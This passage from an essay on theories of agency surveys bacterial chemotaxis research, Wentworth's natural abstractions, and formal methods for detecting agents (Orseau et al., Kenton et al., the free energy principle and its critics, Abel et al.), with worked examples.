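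AI did not develop in the order Brooks forecast. Programs trained mainly on text can now hold a conversation and write software without first learning to move around a physical environment. This counts against his claim about engineering, but much less against studying simple creatures to find out what an agent is. Engineers didn't start from AIXI either, and that is similarly weak evidence against the top-down strategy as a way to understand agency.

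### Wentworth's programme

John Wentworth's research is the best-known current attempt to build a theory of agency from existing systems. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes his hope that researchers will first clear up their confusion about agency and abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside an AI reliably. They would then look among those concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's own search towards it.

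Wentworth discussed agency in *E. coli* and financial markets in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). An outside summary, *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, contrasts his method with MIRI's. MIRI lists the properties it wants and looks for mathematics that satisfies them, while Wentworth studies existing structures and asks what kinds of agent get selected. Evolution shapes bacteria, competition shapes markets and training shapes neural networks. A feature common to all three probably isn't an accident of biology or software, as a feature found in only one might be.

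Markets can also be hard to exploit without having a utility function, as Wentworth argued in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. Suppose a firm has two owners, one who cares only about apples and one who cares only about pears, and either can veto a trade. The firm would refuse to swap 2 apples and 1 pear for 1 apple and 2 pears, and would refuse the reverse swap too. If it were indifferent between these bundles, it would trade 1 apple and 2 pears for 3 apples and 1 pear, since it prefers 3 apples and 1 pear to 2 apples and 1 pear. But the pear owner would veto that trade, so no utility function produces all of these choices. Nobody can lead the firm through a cycle of trades that ends in a loss, though, because every trade it accepts leaves both owners at least as well off.

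Most of Wentworth's recent work concerns abstractions, which are summaries that leave out detail. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he explains that if some abstractions are natural, researchers can learn about them from ordinary physical systems and check the mathematics against those systems. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies uncertainty about how they are moving. If each collision multiplied an error by ten, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after about twenty collisions, which an air molecule goes through in a few billionths of a second. Soon the only useful things left to know about the gas are its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so they should all describe the gas in the same terms.

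A *natural latent* is a summary that an observer could work out from any one of several parts of a system. Once the observer knows it, learning about one part gives no further information about the others. The temperature of a gas is a rough example, since it can be measured from any litre of the gas. If such a summary exists, it contains all the information that one part of the system provides about another.

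This is still some way from a theory of agents. The 2025 update describes natural latents as a foothold and says the search for the next one is wide open. The mathematics can suggest which variables belong in a high-level law, but not what the law is. Wentworth also wants to train different neural networks on real-world data and see whether they represent it in similar ways, but he reports less progress on that.

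A commenter on the update thought it repeated an error that Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who looked at a few examples and jumped straight to a general theory. The commenter also thought the theory lumps together things that seem importantly different, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. This is a fair worry about a programme whose main example is a gas. The advantage of starting from natural systems is that there are many to check, and settling the theory after only a few loses that advantage.

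Bacteria do have a place in the wider programme. *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, an account of Wentworth's ideas whose author wrote it from memory and warns that it may be wrong, divides agent-like things into three groups. Tools have a purpose but no goal, simple agents such as bacteria and thermostats have one fixed goal, and complex agents such as foxes and companies trade off several. The account leaves open how the goals of the parts become the goals of the whole, for example how a person's desire to read a good book arises from cells that show no sign of it.

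### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims towards chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*. The cell alternates between *runs*, when it swims fairly straight for about a second, and *tumbles*, when it turns in a random direction.

An *E. coli* cell cannot steer. It is also too small to compare the food concentrations at its two ends before random jostling turns it round, as Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*. Instead, it compares concentrations over time and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs towards the food therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, so the cell gradually drifts towards the food.

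The comparison depends on a simple chemical memory. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA, and the more active CheA is, the more often the cell tumbles. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA's activity drops in a fraction of a second. But the cell also attaches chemical tags called methyl groups to its receptors, and these make CheA more active. The tags build up over about ten seconds until the activity returns to its starting level, even though the food is still there. Biologists call this *adaptation*. Without it, the activity would stay low for as long as the food was there, and the cell would have little room to respond to a further rise in food.

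Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model in which the activity returns to exactly its old level. In a simplified version, one enzyme adds tags at a constant rate $R$, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate $B$ times the activity $a$. The number of tags $m$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - B\,a.$$

It stops changing only when $a = R/B$. With $R = 1$ and $B = 3$, the activity always settles at ⅓. The concentration of food affects how many tags are needed to reach this level, but not the level itself.

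Engineers call this *integral feedback*, because $m$ adds up (integrates) the gap between the actual activity and its resting level, and then acts to close it. A car's cruise control does the same on a hill. It keeps increasing the power while the car is below the set speed, so it doesn't need to measure how steep the hill is.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral feedback is inherent in Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that a system needs some form of it to keep adapting perfectly when the amounts of its proteins change. Even when experimenters change those amounts dramatically, *E. coli* still adapts precisely. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, found that the same loop also measures how fast the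 concentration is changing while smoothing out rapid noise.

Supporters of the bottom-up strategy hope for results like the claim that integral feedback is necessary. It lets a biologist infer from something observable that a system must contain a particular component, and it applies to cruise control as well as to bacteria. Someone who asked only which cell performs best might not have found it, because a cell with exactly the right amount of each protein could adapt perfectly without integral feedback, though only until those amounts changed.

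### Bits per second

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, asked how fast a cell could climb a gradient given the information it has. They isolated the information that flows from the signal to the behaviour, at a rate of $\dot I$ bits per second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Measuring how closely a cell's behaviour matches the changes in concentration around it would not have been enough. The cell's own swimming causes those changes, so the two match to some degree even in a cell that ignores food.

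They then worked out the best possible rule for when to tumble. If a cell swims at speed $v_0$ and random jostling turns it at a rate $D_r$, the speed $v_d$ at which it drifts up the gradient satisfies

$$\frac{v_d}{v_0} \le F \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2 \;\dot I}{12\, D_r}}.$$

$F$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and for a typical cell it was about 0.53. A cell's maximum speed is proportional to the square root of its information, so it needs four times as much information to double that speed.

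To estimate $\dot I$, Mattingly and colleagues tracked swimming cells to measure the changes in concentration they meet. They also stuck hundreds of cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration around them by 10%, and used fluorescent proteins to measure how CheA's activity responded. They made other recordings at a constant concentration to see how much the activity fluctuates by itself. Finally, they measured how fast free cells climbed real gradients.

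In the steepest gradient, where the concentration changed by about 4% every tenth of a millimetre, a typical cell received about 0.035 bits per second, or one bit in nearly half a minute. Knowing before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling would take about one bit per second. The cell still climbed the gradient at about 1.7 micrometres per second, roughly 8% of its swimming speed. The fastest climb possible with that much information is about 2.6 micrometres per second. Across all the gradients, the cells reached 66 ± 5% of the maximum speed possible with the information they received.

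*E. coli* therefore uses its information well, but gets very little of it. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had suggested a reason in 1977. A cell senses food only when molecules hit its receptors, and they arrive at random. Suppose a cell swims straight up a gradient of 1% per tenth of a millimetre. After one second, the concentration around it is about 0.2% higher. At a concentration of one micromole per litre, about 120,000 molecules reach its sensor each second, and this number varies randomly by about $\sqrt{120{,}000} \approx 350$, or 0.3%. Even a cell that counted every molecule couldn't be sure it was going the right way. Berg and Purcell calculated this physical limit and argued that bacteria come close to it.

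Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) found that *E. coli* senses chemicals far less accurately than the random arrival of molecules would allow. They reported this in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, which *Nature Physics* published in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*. They compared how much information an ideal cell could get from the arrival of every molecule with how much CheA's activity carries in real cells. In shallow gradients, real cells got at most about 1.4% of the available information. In the steepest gradient they got about 10%, because even a poor sensor could detect such a strong signal. Most of the loss came from noise in the cell's own chemistry. In simulations, ideal cells that swam like *E. coli* climbed gradients much faster.

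A cell makes progress toward food over many runs, so it can be wrong about the direction nearly half the time and still end up closer. It can therefore manage without the accuracy that Berg and Purcell assumed it needed, which was enough to get the direction right within a single run.

Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor sensing. The cell has to cope with a very wide range of concentrations, and better sensing might take more energy than it is worth. Evolution has probably also selected *E. coli* for other tasks, such as staying where food is most concentrated. Finding an individual cell that senses near the physical limit would show that *E. coli*'s chemistry can do better, which would point to energy demands or competing tasks as the explanation.

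Endres notes that cells may not need more information. He also cautions that the result rests mainly on information theory and still needs checking against detailed chemical simulations. He mentions a 2010 argument by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola that *E. coli* follows a maximin strategy, which maximises the least food it could get across all the concentration patterns it might meet. An infra-Bayesian agent also chooses by the worst case, so two groups of researchers seem to have arrived at a similar rule, one by studying bacteria and the other by theorising about agents.

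### Two ideals for one cell

Both studies needed an ideal to compare *E. coli* with. The 66% is relative to the best use of the information *E. coli* has, and the 1.4% is relative to the information a perfect sensor would have. Since maximum speed scales with the square root of information, the second figure corresponds to about 12% of an ideal cell's speed. So *E. coli* looks fairly close to ideal or very far from it, depending on whether the ideal cell is limited to *E. coli*'s chemistry. Mattingly and colleagues acknowledge that they could find the shortfall only because they had derived a physical limit to compare the cells with.

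These ideals are much more modest than AIXI. Each describes the best that a swimmer of a certain speed could do at one task, using numbers measured in the laboratory. But they are still normative models, and the experimenters had to choose both the models and the task. They scored cells by climbing speed, so they assumed the goal that the bottom-up strategy is supposed to explain. That choice had some justification, because where food is unevenly distributed, chemotaxis helps bacteria grow more than swimming at random does. But if evolution has also selected cells for staying near food, they may be better at their real task than the 12% figure suggests.

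### Amoebae and clay tokens

The commenter who coined "amoeba-first" feared that studying amoebae would mostly produce irrelevant facts about amoebae. But two results from research on *E. coli*, integral feedback and the bound on climbing speed, apply well beyond that species. Both concern sensing and regulation. Nobody has found anything in *E. coli* that resembles planning several steps ahead or designing a successor, so the objection still holds for the abilities that matter most in an advanced AI.

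The same commenter also objected that nobody knows which features of an amoeba to study. Participants in the forum discussion had this problem with a thermostat, which is much simpler. They agreed about every part of it but couldn't agree on whether it contained a model of its surroundings. One thought it contained an implicit model, because its wiring reflects the fact that heaters raise the temperature. Another replied that the engineers have such a model, while the thermostat only compares two numbers and flips a switch.

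I think this objection mostly holds, and one could have the same argument about the methyl groups in *E. coli*. Mattingly and colleagues avoided it by first working out that an ideal climber would need to know how fast the concentration is changing. They then used this to decide which part of the cell's chemistry to search for that information.

A third objection was to the original claim that nobody can understand human agency without understanding amoeba agency. The critic compared this to saying that nobody can understand digital addition without understanding the clay tokens that Mesopotamian accountants used to count goods. In the critic's view, an abstract thing can be easier to understand than its early forms. A short, plainly written program for addition is easier to follow than the memory contents of a highly optimised one, even if the plain version is too slow for anyone to use.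 Amoebae are simpler than people, but they may be less simple *as agents*. People also sometimes write down their reasoning in formal terms, which makes it much easier to study.

The post's author answered that people already understand addition. If they had only a mysterious board of blinking lights to go on, studying clay tokens might be a good idea, and the author thought agency was still at that stage. The critic agreed, but pointed out that someone could also invent addition just by trying to count things. Another participant defended simple examples by comparing them to the ropes and pulleys in a lift. Fully understanding a lift requires understanding these parts, and studying them helped people learn to build lifts. The critic liked the example but thought it an open question whether an amoeba is a simpler version of the same thing as a human agent or something different.

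The clay-token argument refutes the claim that everyone has to begin with amoebae, but it isn't an argument against studying them, as the critic said more than once. The reply about blinking lights works only if nobody yet has the equivalent of addition. Decision theory arguably is that equivalent for choosing between uncertain outcomes, and a theorist can learn it without studying an amoeba. Simple natural cases are more useful for deciding where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, because there is no such theory for that problem.

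The two sides came closest to agreeing on a more modest use for amoebae. One participant suggested that if we knew exactly why an amoeba is not an intelligent agent, we would also know something an intelligent agent must have. The critic agreed, and thought amoebae were more likely to be useful in this way than as examples of the kind of agency that matters for AI safety.

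## Finding agents in a physical description

A biologist who studies *E. coli* to learn about agency has already assumed that *E. coli* is an agent. With a complete theory, she could work out whether it is one from an unlabelled description of the system's possible states and the rules by which they change. She could also work out where any agent in the system ends, what it believes and what its goals are. Applying the theory to a box of gas should yield no agents, and applying it to a box containing a mouse should yield one, with roughly the same boundary as the mouse.

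No existing proposal can find agents from a physical description alone. Each needs someone to specify part of the answer, such as the agent's boundary, and then derives some of the rest. Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat are useful test cases, because almost nobody thinks the stone is an agent but people disagree about the thermostat.

### Predicting behaviour

Dennett's view is roughly that an agent is anything people can usefully predict by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. He calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. Taking the *physical stance* instead means predicting from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

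Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contrast into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function and usually takes an action that maximises it. The observer averages the predictions of all the devices on a list to get a probability $M_d$ for the recorded outputs, and does the same with a list of agents to get $M_g$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

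$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. An agent knows the whole layout and tries to reach one of the balloons, but makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand. If a device has been in the same situation $T$ times and chose move $i$ on $T_i$ of them, that situation contributes a factor of

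$$\frac{3!\,\prod_i T_i!}{(T+3)!}$$

to $M_d$. For an agent whose every move was the only best one, averaging over all possible error rates gives $1/(T+1)$, where $T$ is now the total number of moves. The chance that this particular balloon is its goal is ¼, so $M_g$ is about $1/(4(T+1))$. (The other three balloons add a little to this.)

Suppose the triangle is moving right over open ground towards a distant balloon, and the observer watches it make three more moves to the right. These moves have a probability of 1/20 under the device explanation and 1/16 under the agent explanation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 56%, hardly better than a guess.

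If a wall stands directly in front of the triangle and a balloon directly behind the wall, the shortest way round is three moves up, two right and three down. The triangle takes this path, which has a probability of 1/36 under the agent explanation. With open ground ahead and its last move up, the triangle goes up twice and then turns right, so no fixed rule for a device covers all three moves. The same thing happens at the next corner. These two situations contribute factors of 1/60 and 1/20, and three others that occur once each contribute ¼, so the path has a probability of 1/76,800 under the device explanation. The odds are now more than 2,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour accounts for nearly all of that evidence, since a straight path of eight moves would give odds of less than 5 to 1.

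But the odds for a straight path keep growing. After $n$ moves they are $(n+2)(n+3)/24$, or about 21 to 1 after 20 moves. A puck sliding across ice towards a balloon would soon count as an agent, because the list of devices gives "keep going" no higher probability than any other rule. A better list, which someone would have to write, would fix this.

Orseau and colleagues' results for their own examples also depend on the lists. The scores below are negative logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so a lower score is better.

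| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with 92% probability |

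The agent's score for the switching path comes from a model that allows agents to change goals. Without that allowance, the score is 92.14 and the same path looks like a device's. Orseau and colleagues also describe a triangle that follows walls. The simple rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes its movement better than the agent model does, though they admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. The rule was almost certain to do better in this test because the only goals on the list were balloons.

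The discussion of stones and thermostats is only informal. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the easier way to predict its path. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

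In principle, the observer could avoid hand-written lists by including every computable device and reward function, weighted by simplicity. For agents, as Orseau and colleagues point out, this means inverting AIXI to infer the reward from behaviour. But the devices then include programs that simulate agents. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the simulator, which puts a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence can ever favour "agent". They suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length, which weakens this effect. They also assume a "clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so the method cannot find an agent's boundary.

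### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

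They illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change starts going left. It also changes direction if they make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

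Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments with two types of variable. Ordinary variables record what happens in one trial, such as which way the mouse chose and where it ended up. *Mechanism variables* record how each ordinary variable depends on others across all trials, such as how slippery the ice is or what rule the mouse uses to choose. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese.
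2. Cut the link between a variable and everything it affects, and see whether the system still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops caring about the ice. It still cares about the cheese, which leads to nothing further in the diagram. So cheese is a goal, and position is only a means to it.
3. Cut the link between the system's output and everything that output affects. If the system now stops responding, its output is a decision, because it was responding only for the sake of the results.

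The output is a diagram that labels decisions and goals and shows which ones belong to the same agent.

A thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

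A falling stone doesn't have even that much agency. Replacing the ground below it with a trampoline would not change its path on the way down. Stronger gravity would change the path, but the change would be the same if nothing depended on where the stone landed, so step 3 rules out calling the path a decision. An ordinary stone has no designer either.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy with fixed parameters will usually keep doing what it learned even if its actions start to have different effects, so they count the training process as the agent. A single *E. coli* cell probably resembles the thermostat. If aspartate became poisonous, the cell would presumably still swim towards it, and only its lineage could adapt. The simplest agent would then be a bacterium plus its evolutionary history, which would be awkward for anyone hoping to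 start from a bacterium alone.

The method can prevent mistakes in safety analysis. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic estimates how good each action would be, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A diagram that shows only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong, and their procedure finds two agents. A less detailed diagram of the same system correctly shows one. The number of agents therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the system.

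The procedure provably gives the right diagram under certain assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility and that experimenters can set each mechanism however they like. It makes errors when other assumptions fail. For example, if a robot and a person have the same utility, its diagram shows them as a single agent.

A deeper problem is that the modeller has to choose the variables. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that nothing defines which variables count as mechanisms. A modeller can describe the mouse with or without separate mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. The same paper calls the procedure theoretical rather than practical. Even so, asking how a system would respond to changes is better than just watching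 it, because it distinguishes a system that succeeds by accident from one whose behaviour depends on its results.

### Drawing a boundary

Orseau and colleagues assume a boundary, and Kenton and colleagues also assume one when they choose variables. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an ambitious attempt to derive the boundary from physics and then derive beliefs as well.

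The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off two other sets from each other. Let $\psi$ be the states outside a system and $\lambda$ the states inside it. A set of variables $b$ is a Markov blanket between them if

$$p(\psi, \lambda \mid b) = p(\psi \mid b)\; p(\lambda \mid b).$$

Once an observer knows $b$, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside. For example, a submarine's crew may know a lot about the sea, but only through the hull and instruments. Someone who already had every reading from these would learn nothing more about the current state of the sea by interviewing the crew.

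Friston divides the blanket into *sensory* states $s$, which the outside can influence directly, and *active* states $a$, which the inside can influence directly. In a cell, these states would belong to the membrane. His argument starts from equations that describe how all the states change, including random noise. He also assumes that the system settles into a *steady state*, in which it visits each possible state with a fixed long-run probability $p^*$.

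The *free energy* is then

$$F(s,a,\lambda) = -\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda) + D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\,\big].$$

The first term is large when the system is in an unusual state. In the second term, $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$ is the beliefs about the outside that the inside supposedly encodes, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far these are from the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would give. Friston's 2013 version claimed that internal and active states always change in a way that reduces $F$. Any system with a Markov blanket would then behave as if it were working out what is outside and acting to stay in its usual states. A fish is usually in water, so on this account being in water acts as one of its goals.

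Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several gaps in this argument. One was that Friston had defined the blanket in two ways. His earlier definition requires that nothing inside directly affects the outside or the sensory states, and that nothing outside directly affects the inside or the active states. His later definition is the statistical one above. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither definition implies the other.

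The counterexample has only four variables (inside, outside, sensory and active), with no direct influence between inside and outside. Its figures imply that, in the steady state, the inside and outside variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 after accounting for the sensory and active variables. This can happen because influence keeps going round the loop, so the inside and outside both carry traces of past blanket states that the present blanket states don't fully capture.

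Biehl and colleagues also found systems that satisfy both definitions but for which no suitable beliefs $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$ exist. In other systems such beliefs exist but can be arbitrarily far from those that Bayes' theorem would give. It therefore does not follow that every system with a blanket appears to have solved an inference problem. They left open whether someone could repair the argument. Their criticism doesn't apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

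In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston and two co-authors replied that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse connections between states, and that the counterexamples don't meet the assumptions of the disputed proof. Newer versions of the principle, including the one in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), avoid the counterexamples. They attribute the beliefs to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket, not to the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different theory, but point out that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket. The submarine's beliefs would then depend only on its hull and instruments, not on what its crew was thinking.

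Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied how often the required conditions hold in systems with weak connections and linear equations, the simplest to which the theory could apply. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases. Besides the blanket, the theory requires that certain circulating flows do not cross the boundary. These flows keep a system moving round without changing how likely each state is, much as stirring keeps tea moving round a cup. Living things have many such flows, and they usually affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them. The systems that met the conditions had an unusual symmetry between these two directions of influence.

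Aguilera and colleagues also questioned how much the theory would explain even if the conditions held. Its equations describe the average change across all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but the actual change on one occasion also depends on how the system got there. They compare this to the statement that organisms in some environment maximise their number of offspring on average, which could be true and still be useless for predicting what one organism will do next.

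Defenders of the free energy principle conceded some points. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) worked out exactly when sparse connections produce a Markov blanket in systems whose steady state follows a bell curve. They left for future work whether realistic models meet these conditions. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discussed an ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues had found in the equations. They credited the criticism with improving everyone's understanding of the theory, but accused Aguilera and colleagues of misinterpreting free energy and its minima.

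*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) raised the philosophical objection. As co-author Baltieri (2021) summarised it in a post with the same title, Markov blankets began as a technical tool for Bayesian inference. A statistician uses one to decide which variables she can ignore, and it is part of her model. In the free energy principle, however, a blanket seems to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a convenient blanket in a model does not justify the claim that it is a real boundary.

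Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that the distinction is helpful but that the two uses lie on a continuum. Other commentators thought the criticism should go further. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that even if one accepts Friston's blankets, they do not achieve what supporters of the principle want them to. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) described the blanket as "in the eye of the beholder".

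The technical critics have the stronger case so far. The replies mostly restrict the principle to systems that meet extra conditions, and nobody has shown that a living cell meets them. A repaired version might locate boundaries, but it still would not distinguish agents from other things that have boundaries, such as the stone, because the principle is supposed to cover any system with a suitable blanket, alive or not.

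### Reading beliefs and needs from a system's states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start from a system with known inputs and outputs and ask how its internal states can be consistently interpreted. An *interpretation map* assigns a set of beliefs to each internal state. The map is consistent only if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the beliefs assigned to that state match the result of updating the old beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

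The Tiger problem from the tests of MC-AIXI-CTW illustrates this. Each growl comes from the tiger's door 85% of the time. Suppose a machine contains a counter that goes up by one for each growl from the left and down by one for each growl from the right. An observer can interpret a count of $n$ as odds of $(0.85/0.15)^n$ that the tiger is on the left, so a count of 1 means 85% and a count of 2 means 97%. This interpretation is consistent because each growl from the left also multiplies the correct odds by $0.85/0.15$.

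Now suppose the counter cannot go above 2 or below −2. A third growl from the left should raise the probability to 99.5%, but the counter doesn't move, so the interpretation fails. Beliefs that stay the same after new evidence must be completely certain, and certainty about the left door would also survive a growl from the right. The only consistent interpretation involving this tiger is therefore that the machine is certain which door the tiger is behind and no growl ever changes that belief. Most people would prefer to say that the machine is roughly Bayesian with a small memory, but an exact definition doesn't allow approximate interpretations. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to describe bounded agents.

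Biehl and Virgo add goals by using a standard type of decision problem called a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which an agent gets rewards but sees only part of the situation. A system counts as solving such a problem if it has a consistent interpretation and its actions are optimal given the beliefs that interpretation assigns to it. For example, if the tiger machine opens a door when its count reaches 2, that must be the best moment to stop listening, given the penalties for listening and for meeting the tiger. But the observer chooses the rewards and penalties. If she makes them all equal, every action is optimal, and even a stone counts as solving the problem. A related proposal, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), leaves out internal states and interprets only what the system visibly does.

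In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define *semantic information*, without using rewards, as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to continue existing. To find it, one imagines scrambling some of the correlations between the system and its environment, then works out how well the system would persist. They measure persistence by whether the system stays in a low-entropy, or ordered, state.

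A simplified example uses survival instead of entropy. Suppose a cell has one bit of information about which side of it has food and one bit about whether the light is red or blue. With both bits, it survives the day 90% of the time. Randomising the food bit would lower this to 50%, while randomising the light bit would not change it, so only the food bit is meaningful to the cell.

On this criterion the stone has no meaningful information, since no correlation with its surroundings helps it to remain a stone. An ordinary thermostat has none either, because it would last about as long if its reading were unrelated to the room's temperature. The room would become uncomfortable, so the information matters to the thermostat's owners. This seems better than calling the thermostat "borderline", because it makes clear whose goal the device serves.

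Kolchinsky and Wolpert's criterion requires someone to specify the boundary between system and environment, and the period over which persistence counts. It also handles some agents badly. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, and the information that guides it upstream does nothing to keep it alive. One could treat the salmon's lineage as the system instead, as with *E. coli* and the poisoned aspartate, but that wouldn't help with an AI system whose goal has nothing to do with its own survival or that of its copies.

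### When almost anything can be an agent

All of these methods have trouble excluding systems that are not agents. A stone solves a decision problem if all the rewards are equal. This is an example of an old result about inferring goals from behaviour, that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. Someone could also say that the stone's goal is to follow exactly the path it follows.

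Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices that the system itself does not determine. They divide the conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

- **Individuality.** An agent needs a boundary, but there are usually several plausible ones. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a reinforcement learner, one could draw the boundary round the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this changes quantities such as which policy is optimal.
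- **Source of action.** An agent must cause its own actions, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Abel and colleagues cite the admission by Kenton and colleagues that their method's answer depends on the choice of variables.
- **Goals.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° acts as if it had the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. Calling this goal meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
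- **Adaptation.** A policy that turns left at red signs and right at blue ones changes its output when its input changes, so in one sense it adapts. It also follows the same fixed rule throughout, so in another sense it doesn't.

If each condition depends on a choice, so does whether a system meets all four. Abel and colleagues call this a philosophical argument and say they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

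Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that drawing a different boundary picks out a different system rather than changing the verdict about the same one. On this view, a person and a person with a stick are two systems, and each may have a definite degree of agency. Abel and colleagues allow that the objection may apply to individuality, but answer that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

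A stronger reply is that the choice of frame can be necessary without being arbitrary, because some frames predict much better than others. In the tests by Orseau and colleagues, the explanation that the triangle running in circles wanted a balloon would have given its path a probability almost 300 million times lower than the device explanation did. Dennett's criterion of usefulness suggests choosing the frame that predicts best. Abel and colleagues mention this as one possible principle and call for research comparing it with others. An observer would still have to choose which hypotheses to compare and how much computation to allow. With enough computation to track every molecule in a mouse, for example, an observer might not need to attribute goals to it.

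Experiments also limit which goals can plausibly be attributed to a system. If the mouse goes right, it may want the cheese or the right-hand square itself, and moving the cheese can help show which. Kenton and colleagues' results still depend on the choice of variables, as causal claims generally do. Whether "diet" causes heart disease depends on what a researcher counts as diet, but few people conclude from this that medicine cannot discover causes.

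The comparison with physics also weakens the claim that the choice is arbitrary. Velocity depends on a reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, and they know which quantities stay the same in all frames. Nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues have shown convincingly that every known criterion needs some prior choice, but not that all choices are equally good, which would require comparing them.

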